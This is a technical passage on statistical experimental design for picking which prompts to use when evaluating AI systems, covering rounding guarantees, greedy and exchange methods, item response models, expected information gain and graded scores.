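### Swapping guided by regret minimisation

The samplers above are designed for particular criteria. Allen-Zhu and colleagues aim for a list that is good under all the usual criteria at once, by requiring it to retain most of the fractional solution's information in every direction. If it retains at least a share τ in every direction, then every variance and the value of each of these criteria are at most 1/τ times what they are under the fractional solution.

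Their method works as follows:

1. Transform the prompt vectors so that the information matrix of the fractional solution becomes the identity matrix.
2. Start from any k prompts and calculate N, the transformed information matrix of this list.
3. Calculate W = (cI + αN)⁻², where α = √d/ε and c makes the diagonal of W add up to 1. W gives most weight to the directions that the list measures poorly.
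4. Remove the listed prompt with the smallest xᵀWx/(1 − 2αxᵀW^(1/2)x), ignoring any for which the denominator is not positive.
5. Add the unlisted prompt with the largest xᵀWx/(1 + 2αxᵀW^(1/2)x).
6. Repeat from step 3 until the smallest eigenvalue of N exceeds 1 − 3ε, or for k/ε swaps.

The proof treats the swaps as a repeated game. In each round, an imaginary player spreads weight over directions and loses more when the next swap adds information in the directions with more weight. The player's regret is the total loss minus the loss from the best fixed choice in hindsight, which is to put all the weight on the direction where the swaps added the least information. An upper bound on regret therefore gives a lower bound on the final list's information in its weakest direction.

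The theorem covers the A, D, E, V and G criteria, with or without a prior. If the number of prompts k is at least 5d/ε², where d is the number of abilities, and ε is at most 1/3, the factor is at most 1 + 8ε. For d = 4 and ε = 0.1, 2,000 prompts guarantee a factor of at most 1.8. Guaranteeing 1.1 would require 128,000. The limit of 1/3 on ε is too high, because the proof uses the inequality 1/(1 − 3ε) ≤ 1 + 6ε, which holds only for ε up to 1/6. The proof therefore requires at least 720 prompts for four abilities. Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, and in their experiments the method worked with as few as 1.2d selections.

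A guarantee that holds in every direction is necessarily loose for any single criterion. In the three-prompt example, the algebra pair has a precision of 1 for legal knowledge, counting the prior, compared with 1.335 in the D-optimal fractional solution. The pair retains 75% of the precision in this worst direction, so the guarantee is only that its D factor is at most 1.34. Its actual D factor relative to the fractional solution is 1.03.

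Chen and Biros (2025), in *Extensions of the Regret-Minimization Algorithm for Optimal Design*, start with an empty list and add one point at a time. They also replace the formula for W with one based on entropy, in which the weight on a direction falls exponentially with the information already collected in that direction. They prove a factor of 1 + ε if k is at least 16d log d/ε², and a prior of the form λI does not change this requirement. For four abilities and 100 prompts, the factor is about 1.94. Their analysis assumes that points can repeat, though the algorithm never picks a point twice.

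They first tested the method on 2,000 artificial points with 100 features. It came closer to the relaxed optimum than the swapping method did under A, D, E and V, with the largest differences at small budgets. The old and new formulas for W performed almost identically.

They then used several methods to choose images for people to label, trained a classifier on those images, and measured its accuracy on the rest. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten types of image, 40 features per image) and ImageNet-50 (50 types, 50 features per image).

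| Dataset and number of images | Uniform random | Largest fractions | Random, weighted by fraction | Greedy removal | Regret method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 66.1 | 78.6 | 71.7 | 79.9 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 82.2 | 89.0 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 89.7 |
| ImageNet-50, 50 | 48.0 | 63.7 | 53.4 | 73.5 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet-50, 150 | 72.1 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 82.9 |

The choice of rounding method mattered most when the budget was close to the number of features. On handwritten digits, accuracy from picking the images with the largest fractions fell from 90.5% with 20 images to 88.9% with 60, while accuracy with the regret method rose from 92.0% to 93.1%. The regret method did not always have the highest accuracy. On ImageNet-50, picking one image from each of 150 clusters gave 83.8%, and in a separate CIFAR-10 test, its version with a prior came third with 20 images and second with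 40. Classifier accuracy is also only indirectly related to the variance that the methods minimise. Still, these results are a good reason not to settle for the largest fractions or weighted coin flips.

### Greedy selection and submodularity

Greedy selection, which adds the best remaining prompt at each step, does not need the relaxation. Its 63% guarantee depends on submodularity, the property that a prompt adds less to a longer list. Formally, a function F of the list is submodular if

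F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ≥ F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T)

whenever T contains all of S and prompt i is in neither. Gaussian information gain has this property. Adding a prompt gains ½ log(1 + xᵀCx), and running other prompts first can only reduce the variance xᵀCx.

Greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest information gain attainable with k prompts. Let G be that highest gain and F the gain of the current list. Adding all k prompts of the best list would bring the gain to at least G. By submodularity, the gains from adding each of those prompts alone sum to at least G − F, so at least one of them would raise the gain by (G − F)/k or more. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏG, which is less than G/e.

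This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because information is measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the best 100 prompts would reduce the variance of each of four abilities from 1 to 0.04. A list with 63% of that information could leave each variance at 0.13, a D factor of more than 3. The proof also needs the prior. Without one, the gain from an empty list is undefined, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that log det of the information matrix can be negative, in which case a percentage of it guarantees nothing.

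Summed variance is not submodular. Suppose algebra and legal knowledge are independent abilities with prior variances of 1 and 9. A noiseless algebra prompt on its own reduces the summed variance by 1. If the evaluator has already run a noiseless prompt that reveals the sum of the two abilities, each ability has a variance of 0.9. The algebra prompt then determines both abilities and reduces the summed variance by 1.8. The 63% guarantee therefore does not carry over to A, and it does not carry over to V or c either.

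Greedy selection can also go wrong when the best single prompt is not in the best set. Suppose both abilities have prior variance 1, the budget is two prompts, and the pool contains an algebra prompt (2, 0), a legal prompt (0, 2) and a mixed prompt (1.5, 1.5). Greedy selection takes the mixed prompt first because it is the best single choice, then adds one of the others, which gives a summed posterior variance of 0.57. The algebra and legal prompts together would give 0.40, so the A factor is 1.42.

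### Removing prompts from the fractional solution

Greedy removal instead starts with too many prompts and repeatedly drops the one whose removal does the least harm. Mariet and Sra prove that when it starts with s₀ prompts and no prior, the summed variance of the final list is at most (s₀ − d + 1)/(k − d + 1) times that of the starting set. Starting from a pool of 5,000 gives a useless factor of 52, but they also propose starting with only the prompts that have a nonzero fraction.

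With four abilities and a budget of 100, the reduced fractional solution has at most 110 such prompts. Running all 110 would be at least as informative as the fractional solution, so the guaranteed factor is 107/97, or about 1.10.

The same bound holds with a prior. Let hᵢ = xᵢᵀM⁻¹xᵢ, where M is the precision matrix of the current set of s prompts. Removing prompt i raises the summed variance by xᵢᵀM⁻²xᵢ/(1 − hᵢ). If we weight each increase by 1 − hᵢ, the numerators add up to at most tr M⁻¹ and the weights add up to at least s − d, so the weighted average increase is at most tr M⁻¹/(s − d). The best removal does no worse than this average, so it multiplies the summed variance by at most 1 + 1/(s − d). Multiplying these factors from s = 110 down to s = 101 gives 107/97 again. The argument also works for V and c, and a similar one gives a D factor of 1.10.

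At this budget, this guarantee is much stronger than those of the more elaborate methods for distinct prompts, but it depends on having few abilities. With 65 abilities, up to 2,245 prompts could have nonzero fractions, and the bound would be 61. In Chen and Biros's image tests, greedy removal started from a random set instead, so it may perform better than those results suggest.

### Exchange

An exchange method starts with any list and swaps a listed prompt for an unlisted one whenever this improves the criterion. It stops when no swap would improve it further. The statistician Valerii Fedorov developed the classic version. In the example with the mixed prompt, one swap turns the greedy list into the best list.

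For the D-optimality criterion with no prior and no repeated prompts, *A Local Search Framework for Experimental Design* (2020) proves that the exchange method attains at least (k − d − 1)/k of the optimum, where k is the number of prompts selected and d is the number of parameters. With d = 4 and k = 100, this is 95%.

A similar result holds with a prior. In a list of k prompts, the smallest hᵢ, call it h, is at most d/k. If swapping that prompt for an unlisted one never increases det M, every unlisted prompt has an hⱼ of at most h/(1 − h). These values are the marginal values for D. Because log det M is concave, they limit how much any other selection, whole or fractional, could improve it. The limit is k × (h/(1 − h) − h), which is at most d²/(k − d). Dividing by d and exponentiating gives a D factor of at most exp(d/(k − d)), or 1.04 for four abilities and 100 prompts.

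The results for other criteria are less favourable. *A Local Search Framework for Experimental Design* notes that exchange for A can stop at arbitrarily bad lists, but proves that it works well if some nearly optimal list measures all directions about equally well. For E, exchange can fail even when such a list exists, though a version with a smoothed criterion works. Mariet and Sra found that greedy removal from the relaxed solution gave designs as good as those from Fedorov's method in a fraction of the time.

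### Why the guarantees need a large enough budget

Nikolov and colleagues prove that A-optimal selection is NP-hard when k = d and there is no prior, as Yang and colleagues expected. They also prove that, for some constant c > 1, it is NP-hard even to find a list within a factor c of the best. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite a similar result for D-optimal selection. So unless P = NP, no fast method can come arbitrarily close to the optimum at every budget. The theorems above avoid this limit by requiring more prompts than abilities.

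Criteria also differ in how many prompts they need. Nikolov and colleagues show that for the E criterion, any method that compares its list with the standard relaxation needs a budget of order d/ε² to prove a factor of 1 + ε. Allen-Zhu and colleagues require a budget of the same order, so for E such methods could improve only the constant.

The table compares the guarantees for four abilities and a budget of 100.

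| Method | Criteria | Proof covers distinct prompts? | Guaranteed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fractions | any | yes | none |
| Volume sampling with repeats | A | no | 1.03 |
| Volume sampling without repeats | A | yes | about 1.3 |
| Determinantal sampling | A, c, D, V | yes | 2.8 |
| Regret-guided swaps | A, D, E, V, G | yes | none below 720 prompts |
| Regret method with entropy | A, D, E, V, G | no | 1.94 |
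| Greedy selection | D | yes | 63% of information gain |
| Greedy removal from nonzero fractions | A, c, D, V | yes | 1.10 |
| Exchange | D | yes | 1.05 |

### Checking one particular list

An evaluator can check a finished list without these theorems, because no list can have a better criterion value than the relaxed optimum. Dividing the list's criterion value by the relaxed optimum gives an upper limit on the approximation factor. For the algebra pair, this limit is √(35.22/33), or about 1.03. Greedy selection finds the same pair, but a much worse list could also satisfy its 63% guarantee.

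The relaxed value must be the true optimum or an upper bound on it. In the example, the determinant was 34.84 after one step of mirror descent. Comparing this value with 33 would give a slightly too favourable factor, because the solver had not finished. The formula for the remaining possible improvement gives 0.074 on the log det scale, so the optimum is at most 34.84 × exp(0.074), or about 37.5. The algebra pair's factor is therefore at most 1.07.

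Rounding doesn't require running any prompts, so the evaluator can try several methods and keep the list with the lowest criterion value. A sensible routine is to build one list by greedy selection and another by greedy removal from the nonzero fractions, improve both by exchange, and then do the check. If the factor is 1.02, better rounding could reduce the criterion by at most 2%, and errors in the prompt vectors are probably a bigger concern.

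A large factor is harder to interpret, because even the best real list may fall well short of the relaxed optimum. For the A criterion without a prior, Nikolov and colleagues prove that the ratio between the two can be as large as k/(k − d + 1), even when prompts can repeat. With four abilities (d = 4), this is 1.03 for 100 runs (k = 100) but 2.5 for five runs.

### Running the same prompt more than once

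The linear model assumes that noise is independent between runs. If this is true of repeated runs of the same prompt, a second run adds another full xxᵀ to the information matrix, and the relaxation can let a prompt's fraction exceed 1, up to some limit b. Allen-Zhu and colleagues allow repetition by putting b copies of each prompt in the pool. They add that repetition makes no sense when asking again would produce the same answer, as with the label of an image.

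Language models are usually somewhere in between, because repetition averages out chance in the answers but not the effect of a misleading phrase in the prompt. Suppose the prompt's own peculiarity accounts for a share q of the noise variance of 1. The average score over r runs then has noise variance q + (1 − q)/r, so the r runs together provide as much information as

1/(q + (1 − q)/r)

runs of different prompts with the same vector.

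| Share of noise due to the prompt (q) | 2 runs | 10 runs | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The factor of 1.03 for volume sampling holds only for the first row. With q = 0.5, ten runs of the best prompt give less information than two different prompts of equal quality. If the system always gives the same answer to the same prompt and the scoring is consistent, q is 1 and repeating a prompt adds no information about ability.

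An evaluator can estimate q by running a few prompts several times each and comparing the variation within prompts with the total variation that the model leaves unexplained. They can then include repeats without changing the selection method, by adding them to the pool as extra prompts. For q = 0.5, the second run of a prompt adds 0.33 times as much information as the first, and the third adds 0.17 times as much, so these runs enter the pool with vectors 0.58x and 0.41x, each available once. If the selected list includes a later run but not an earlier one, replacing the later run with the earlier one can only improve the list. The selection will then include extra runs only where they add more than a new prompt would, for example because few prompts in the pool test some ability.

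A prompt's peculiarities are sometimes part of what the evaluator wants to measure. If a company sends one fixed instruction to a system thousands of times a day, the evaluator may want to know how often the system follows that exact instruction, including any effect of an ambiguous phrase in it. Each repeated run with independent random variation then gives new evidence about that rate, and the evaluator could not learn the phrase's effect from any number of other prompts.

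## Pass-or-fail answers: which guarantees survive

In the linear model, an evaluator can calculate before running a prompt how much information it will provide. With pass-or-fail answers, that amount depends on how likely the system is to pass, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

In the logistic models of item response theory, the log-odds of a pass are z = x·θ − b, and the pass probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). In this section, x is a prompt's discrimination times its weights on the abilities, and b is its difficulty on the log-odds scale. If y is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the log-likelihood of one answer is

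yz − log(1 + exp(z)).

Its slope with respect to θ is (y − p)x, and differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)xxᵀ. Fisher information is this curvature with the sign reversed, so each prompt adds

p(1 − p) xxᵀ

to the information matrix. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a prompt that the system passes half the time, 0.09 at a pass rate of 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. An evaluator therefore needs about 25 prompts with a 99% pass rate to learn as much as from one prompt with a 50% pass rate and the same vector.

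The most informative prompt for a strong system can be nearly useless for a weak one, so the evaluator cannot choose well without some idea of θ.

### Plugging in a guess

The simplest approach is to calculate each prompt's weight p(1 − p) at a guess θ₀ for θ and hold it fixed, as in the earlier calculation of prompt vectors. The problem then has the same form as the linear model, so the relaxation, its bound and all the rounding theorems apply to the rescaled vectors √(p(1 − p)) x. Statisticians call the result a locally optimal design. Huan and colleagues consider it relatively crude, because it ignores the uncertainty about θ and can depend sharply on the guess.

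The guarantees hold only for a system whose ability is θ₀. If θ₀ is a wrong guess, the size of the error depends on how fast the weights p(1 − p) change with the log-odds. The derivative of log p(1 − p) with respect to the log-odds is 1 − 2p, which always lies between −1 and 1. So if every predicted log-odds is off by at most δ, every weight is off by a factor of at most exp(δ). For any list of prompts, the true precision matrix is then between exp(−δ) and exp(δ) times the predicted one in every direction.

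Allen-Zhu and colleagues list two properties that the A, D, E, V and G criteria all have, with or without a prior. The criterion never gets worse when information increases (monotonicity), and multiplying the precision matrix by some t below 1 multiplies the criterion by at most 1/t (scaling). So the chosen list's true criterion value is at most exp(δ) times its predicted value, and the truly best list's predicted value is at most exp(δ) times its true value. If the chosen list is within a factor r of the best at θ₀, it is therefore within a factor r × exp(2δ) of the best at the true θ. This bound is derived here from the two properties and is not a published theorem.

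| Largest error in log-odds (δ) | A predicted pass rate of 50% could really be as high as | Factor exp(2δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 73% | 7.4 |

For four abilities and 100 prompts, greedy removal from the fractional solution had a guaranteed factor of 1.10. An error of 0.1 raises it to 1.34, and an error of 0.5 to 3.0.

A guess from past systems alone is rarely that good. If an ability has prior variance 1 and a prompt has x = 1, the typical error in the prompt's log-odds is 1. Reducing that error to 0.2, which gives a factor of about 1.5, would take 96 answers to such prompts even if the system passed each of them half the time. An evaluator limited to 100 answers would therefore have a useful guarantee for only the last four. Updating the guess during testing helps, but the evaluator still has to choose the early prompts using a poor guess.

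The bound is loose for prompts of medium difficulty because the weight is almost flat near a pass rate of 50%, so most of the danger comes from very easy and very hard prompts. If every prompt in the pool has a predicted log-odds between −0.5 and 0.5, and the errors are at most 0.5, the weights can fall by at most 16% and rise by at most 6%. This gives a factor of 1.27 instead of 2.7.

An evaluator with no guess can give every prompt the same weight, which is equivalent to guessing a 50% pass rate for each. If the true pass rates all lie between 10% and 90%, the true weights lie between 0.09 and 0.25, and the factor is at most 0.25/0.09, or about 2.8. If the pass rates range from 1% to 99%, the factor is at most about 25. Chen and Biros give a related reason for equal weights in their 2025 paper on regret minimisation. When no labels are available, the unweighted V criterion appears in both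 an upper and a lower bound on a classifier's excess loss, so choosing a list of prompts that does well on this criterion limits the excess loss.

The target of the evaluation can also depend on the guess. The average pass rate over m target prompts is not a linear function of θ. Its gradient at θ₀ is (1/m) Σ p(1 − p)x, which is the vector c to use for c-optimality. Target prompts that the system almost always passes contribute little to c. If the guess is wrong, c may point in the wrong direction, and the exp(2δ) bound doesn't cover that error.

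### Methods that use a guess

Chen and Biros (2024), in *FIRAL*, extended the whole procedure to logistic models. They fit the model to a small labelled set to get θ₀, solve the relaxation by mirror descent and round the solution by regret minimisation. Their criterion is the average variance of the predicted log-odds over the pool, with each prediction weighted by p(1 − p), and they prove upper and lower bounds on the classifier's excess loss in terms of this criterion. Their final bound on that loss includes a factor of 2exp(2α₀), where α₀ is a constant, to account for using θ₀ in place of the true parameters. This factor has the same exponential form as the one above.

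Their model also allows more than two kinds of answer. With c kinds and d abilities there are d(c − 1) parameters, and each prompt contributes a matrix of higher rank instead of a multiple of xxᵀ. An evaluator who records answers as correct, wrong or refused would have eight parameters for four abilities. For ε below 1, the rounding theorem guarantees a factor of 1 + ε at θ₀ with at least (32D + 16√D)/ε² new labels, where D is the number of parameters. Even a factor close to 2 therefore requires more than 160 prompts for four parameters and more than 301 for eight. In tests on three image collections, the method had lower classification error than five alternatives, so it probably works better than the theorem guarantees. *A Scalable Algorithm for Active Learning* (2024) writes the relaxation with the information from earlier labels as a fixed matrix, which takes the place of the prior precision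 A in the linear model.

The same rescaling works for other kinds of score. In *A-optimal Designs under Generalized Linear Models*, the weight of an observation is

(rate at which the mean score changes with x·θ)² / (variance of the score).

For pass-or-fail answers this is p(1 − p). For a Poisson count, such as the number of factual errors in a long answer, it is the mean count if the logarithm of the mean is linear in θ. The paper's lift-one algorithm finds A-optimal shares of the observations for a given guess. It takes one setting at a time, calculates its best share from a formula and rescales the others to fit. It converges only at an optimum. In simulated logistic experiments with two to seven yes-or-no factors, it was faster than simulated annealing and three specialised algorithms.

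A second algorithm, ForLion, handles factors that vary continuously. For an experiment on packaged potatoes, its design used 21 distinct settings and matched the A-efficiency of a published design that used 29. It needed fewer settings in 96 of 100 simulated sets of parameters. Neither algorithm limits the share of a single setting, so both are better suited to templates that can generate many fresh prompts of one type than to a pool of single-use prompts.

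The same paper has a formula for the case with exactly as many settings as parameters. Other things being equal, each setting's share of the runs is proportional to one over the square root of its weight. A prompt type with a 99% pass rate then gets about five times as many runs as one with a 50% pass rate, because each run is less informative and no other type measures the same direction. Discarding every easy prompt would therefore be a mistake if some ability has only easy prompts.

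### A test on reward models

The most relevant experiment for language models comes from training reward models, which are networks that score answers according to human preferences. People compare two answers and say which is better, and each comparison costs money. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, used D-optimality to choose the comparisons. They assume that the first answer wins with a probability p that depends on the difference between the two rewards through the same logistic curve. If the reward is a weighted sum of features φ, one comparison adds

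p(1 − p)(φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ

to the information matrix. A useful comparison therefore involves answers with quite different features and similar rewards.

Shen and colleagues take the features from the reward model's last hidden layer and the estimate of p from the previous round of training. They tested eight selection methods on answers from three open language models to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using an existing reward model in place of human annotators. For the same number of comparisons, the D-optimal rule and a version that also counts information from earlier rounds gave better rankings of new answers, with less variation between runs.

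Two of the methods that Shen and colleagues beat each use half of the formula. One maximises the determinant without the weights p(1 − p), and the other picks the comparisons with p closest to 0.5 and ignores the features. This is good evidence that a plugged-in guess is useful even when it comes from a half-trained model. But Shen and colleagues calculate each comparison's marginal value once, with the whole candidate pool included, instead of solving the relaxation and rounding it. They then choose the comparisons with the highest values. This is fast but has no approximation guarantee, because it ignores overlap within the batch. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining worked better.

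### Averaging over the prior

An evaluator who doesn't trust a single guess of θ can draw m values from the prior, calculate the criterion for each and minimise the average. Suppose one ability has prior mean 0 and prior variance 4, the log-odds of passing each prompt are 2(θ − β), and the budget is two prompts. The evaluator could use two prompts of medium difficulty (β = 0), or spread the difficulty with an easy prompt (β = −1) and a hard one (β = 1). With a guess of θ₀ = 0, the predicted variance is 0.44 for the medium pair and 0.92 for the spread pair, so the medium pair looks much better. Averaged over the prior, the predicted variance is 1.81 for the medium pair and 1.50 for the spread pair, so the spread pair is better. The medium prompts give little information about a system whose ability is 2 or −2, and such systems are common under this prior.

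The average stays convex in the fractions because each term is convex. The only change to the mirror descent procedure is to average each prompt's marginal value over the draws. The relaxed optimum still bounds every real list, so the evaluator can divide a finished list's average criterion by that optimum, as before. This bound applies to the m draws, not the whole prior. Recalculating the list's criterion on fresh draws can show whether the selection has adapted to the old ones.

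The guarantees from the rounding theorems weaken much more. To guarantee the average, a regret-based method must keep information in every direction for every draw. One way to express this is to stack the m precision matrices along the diagonal of one large matrix, which has md rows instead of d. With four abilities and 50 draws, the dimension rises from 4 to 200. If the requirement in *FIRAL* carried over to these stacked matrices, even a guarantee within a factor of 2 would require over 6,600 prompts.

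The limit on fractional prompts also rises. Keeping all m precision matrices the same takes m times as many equations, so with four abilities and 50 draws the limit is 501 instead of 11. Huan and colleagues note that there is no general limit on the number of distinct observations when the average is over infinitely many values of θ. An evaluator can still round by greedy removal or exchange, but has to rely on checking the finished list instead of on a theorem.

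Averaging the weights is a compromise that takes less computation. The evaluator replaces p(1 − p) with its prior average for each prompt and rescales the prompt's vector once, so every rounding theorem applies again in dimension d. However, the resulting criterion understates the average posterior variance. Suppose a prompt gives information 4 for half of all systems and 0 for the rest, and the prior variance is 1. The average posterior variance is (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6, but averaging the information first gives 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. The error is always in this direction because posterior variance is a convex function of information.

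Averaging the trace of the information matrix is simpler still, and Huan and colleagues report an information-theoretic justification for it. The trace is a sum over prompts, so sorting the pool by each prompt's contribution finds the exact optimum. But this criterion has no term for overlap, so it can fill the list with copies of one prompt.

Another option is to minimise the worst case over θ. For a finite set of draws, the maximum of convex functions is convex, so the relaxation and its bound still apply. But one implausible draw can determine the whole selection.

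### Expected information gain

All of these methods use Fisher information to approximate the posterior. Expected information gain uses the posterior itself. It is the average reduction in the entropy of θ, and an equivalent formula is often easier to calculate:

expected information gain = H(answers) − average over θ of H(answers given θ),

where H is entropy. The first term measures how unpredictable the answers are now, and the second how unpredictable they would be if the evaluator already knew θ.

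*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) shows why both terms matter with an example from 20 Questions, in which a language model has to identify a person. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which falls to 0.17 once the person is known, so the question provides 0.80 bits of information. The answer to whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but this question provides only 0.01 bits of information, because the model cannot predict the answer even when the person is known and the entropy stays at 0.88. A prompt that every system passes half the time by luck is similarly uninformative.

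Maximum entropy sampling uses only the first term, which is enough in the linear model with constant noise but not for pass-or-fail answers. Choudhury and colleagues' method does the calculation without prompt vectors. It needs only a set of hypotheses and a way to simulate the answer under each, for which they use a language model.

**The greedy guarantee.** Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk (2020), in *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions*, prove that expected information gain is submodular for any distribution of answers, provided that the answers are independent given θ. The reason is short. Adding prompt i to a list S gains

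H(yᵢ given the answers to S) − H(yᵢ given θ).

A longer list can only lower the first term on average. The second term doesn't depend on the list, since the other answers add no information once θ is known. So lengthening the list never increases the gain from adding a prompt, and greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest attainable gain. According to Huan and colleagues, no polynomial-time method can improve on that percentage for submodular functions in general.

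The convex relaxation, however, does not carry over to pass-or-fail answers. Expected information gain is not a function of a sum of matrices, so 0.3 of a pass-or-fail answer has no natural meaning. One can still extend the problem to fractions by including each prompt at random, with probability equal to its fraction, and averaging the gain over the resulting lists. Existing methods optimise this average, called the multilinear extension, only approximately before rounding. Huan and colleagues stress that it is quite different from the convex relaxation.

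An evaluator can still check how close a finished list is to the best one, because submodularity bounds the best list's gain. The gain of the best k prompts is at most the finished list's gain plus the k largest gains from adding one more prompt to it. If a list of 100 prompts gains 8 bits, and no remaining prompt would add more than 0.01 bits, the best list of 100 gains at most 9 bits. The finished list therefore achieves at least 8/9 (about 89%) of the maximum, which is much better than the general guarantee.

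**Estimating the gain.** With 100 pass-or-fail answers there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible results, so the evaluator has to simulate:

1. Draw a large number of θ values from the prior.
2. Pick some of them as simulated systems, and generate answers to the prompts selected so far.
3. For each simulated system, weight all the θ values by how well they explain its answers, and use the weights to predict its pass probability on every remaining prompt.
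4. For each remaining prompt, average the entropy of these predictions and subtract the average entropy given θ.
5. Add the prompt with the largest result to the list and return to step 2.

Simulation introduces two kinds of error. First, if every estimated gain is off by at most e, each greedy choice may be up to 2e worse than the best one, and over k prompts the guarantee weakens by up to 2ke. For 100 prompts and errors of 0.01 bits, that is 2 bits. Second, a set of m draws has an entropy of at most log₂ m, so the estimated gain from 1,000 draws cannot exceed 10 bits. Reducing the standard deviation of each of four abilities to a fifth takes about 9.3 bits, so 1,000 draws are barely enough. Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk reduce computation by adding several prompts per step without recalculating the gains in between, but this weakens the guarantee.

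In the two-prompt example, the expected information gain is 0.87 bits for the spread pair and 0.85 bits for the medium pair. The spread pair is better by both this measure and the averaged variance, but the small difference in expected information gain makes the choice look almost unimportant.

Evaluators can simulate expected posterior variance in the same way, and it is closer to what they usually want. It has no comparable guarantee, because variance reduction is not submodular even in the linear model. Researchers have derived weaker guarantees for greedy selection that depend on how far a criterion departs from submodularity. Huan and colleagues cite bounds on this departure for the A criterion in linear models, but not for pass-or-fail answers in general. A sensible compromise is to build a list using expected information gain, then compare its simulated posterior variance with that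 of a few alternatives.

### Where the Fisher approximation fails

Fisher information describes the posterior well when there are many answers and the posterior is close to Gaussian. With few answers, it can be far off. In the two-prompt example, the exact expected posterior variances are 1.40 for the medium pair and 1.28 for the spread pair, compared with 1.81 and 1.50 from the averaged Fisher formula. Two answers to medium prompts show fairly reliably whether the ability is above or below zero. The Fisher formula doesn't account for this because it measures only how well the answers separate nearby values of θ. It still ranks the two pairs correctly here, but that isn't guaranteed in general.

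**Uniform results** cause a different error. If a system passes every prompt and there is no prior, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability is infinite and the Fisher information at that estimate is zero. A prior keeps the estimate finite, but the posterior is lopsided because the passes rule out low abilities and barely limit how high the ability could be. For example, with a prior variance of 25 and ten passes on ten prompts whose log-odds of a pass equal the ability θ, the Gaussian approximation at the most probable value has a mean of 4.1 and a variance of 5.0, while the exact posterior has a mean of 5.7 and a variance of 7.5. Evaluators of strong systems will often get such results and should calculate the posterior numerically, which is easy for a few abilities.

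**Answers that are correlated even given θ** cause problems for both approaches. The Fisher formula overcounts redundant paraphrases, as the linear model does. Expected information gain can account for the correlation if the model includes it, but then it need not be submodular. Suppose one prompt's result depends on both the system's ability and the judge's leniency, and a second prompt measures only the judge's leniency. The second prompt is useless on its own for learning about ability, but becomes useful once the evaluator has run the first.

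Adding the judge's leniency to θ as another unknown restores independence. The 63% guarantee then applies to the information about the ability and the judge together, but not to the information about the ability alone, so a greedy list might include prompts that mainly give information about the judge.

### Using graded scores

Some of these difficulties come from reducing a richer score to pass or fail. Suppose a judge's score has Gaussian noise of constant variance, and the evaluator records only whether it exceeds a pass mark. If the expected score is exactly at the pass mark, the pass-or-fail result retains 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the raw score. If the expected score is two standard deviations away, the result retains only 13%. Keeping the raw score avoids this loss. Because the noise variance is constant, the linear model then applies with all its guarantees, and the evaluator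 doesn't need to guess θ.

Real scores usually have limits, and their noise may shrink near them. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) model scores between 0 and 1 with a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ follows the logistic curve and whose variance is kμ(1 − μ). They estimate k, which measures noise, separately for each combination of dataset and scoring method. The main part of the Fisher information is μ(1 − μ)/k, the pass-or-fail formula divided by k. In their data, 1/√k averaged 3.17, so under the model a graded score provides about ten times as much information as a pass or failure with the same mean. The weights still depend on θ through μ, and the wrong-guess bound is unchanged.

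They tested the model on summarisation, translation, question answering and the detection of personal data, with 21 language models and nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. In each trial they held out four models, estimated the prompts' difficulties from the other 17, and chose prompts for the held-out models as scores came in. Using 2% of the prompts, the method's rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.75 with the rankings from all prompts. The same number of random prompts reached 0.62, and a fixed set that had separated the other 17 models well reached 0.71. When the method ranked one model above another, it was right 99% of the time, but it reported 51% of pairs as ties when the full results supported ties for only 26%.

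The fixed set had a lower average than the adaptive method but did better in four of the nine combinations. It was riskier with unfamiliar models. When Balkır and colleagues held out whole model families, the fixed set ranked three new models perfectly in five combinations and in roughly reverse order in two. They didn't run the same method on scores reduced to pass or fail, so the study doesn't isolate the value of graded scores.

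In six of the nine combinations, the assumed variance formula predicted the observed variances worse than a constant would have. This didn't seem to harm the rankings, and one of the six had the best rankings of all nine. But the method makes little use of the formula. Because the variance depends on θ, the complete Fisher information has a second term, (1 − 2μ)²/2, for the information about ability that the amount of noise provides. Balkır and colleagues leave this term out. It is correct under the model, but the model is only roughly right. Including the term when selecting prompts changed nothing in eight combinations. In the noisiest one, it shifted the selection towards prompts with scores near 0 or 1, and Kendall's τ fell from 0.67 to 0.38.

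Graded scores also need their own calibration, since difficulties estimated for one scoring method don't carry over to another. Balkır and colleagues ran their 17 calibration models at four temperature settings each, equivalent to 68 complete evaluations. The method therefore saves work overall only after about 70 further evaluations on the same dataset. Fewer calibration runs would lower that number. A developer who tests dozens of versions of a model could reach it quickly, but someone with three systems to compare and no past scores would do less work by running every prompt.

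## Choosing the next prompt after seeing earlier answers

In the linear-Gaussian model with known noise, using each answer to choose the next prompt brings no benefit. An adaptive plan may choose different prompts depending on the answers, but it always produces some list of k prompts, and the posterior covariance for that list is the same whatever the answers were. The plan's average criterion value is therefore an average over the lists it might produce, none of which is better than the best fixed list. The evaluator may as well choose the whole list in advance and run it all at once.

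This argument assumes that the evaluator knows the prompt vectors and the noise levels. If they don't know how noisy a judge is on essays compared with code, they can estimate this from the first few scores and choose later prompts better. The argument also assumes that the criterion depends only on the covariance, which is not true when the goal is to pick the best of several configurations.

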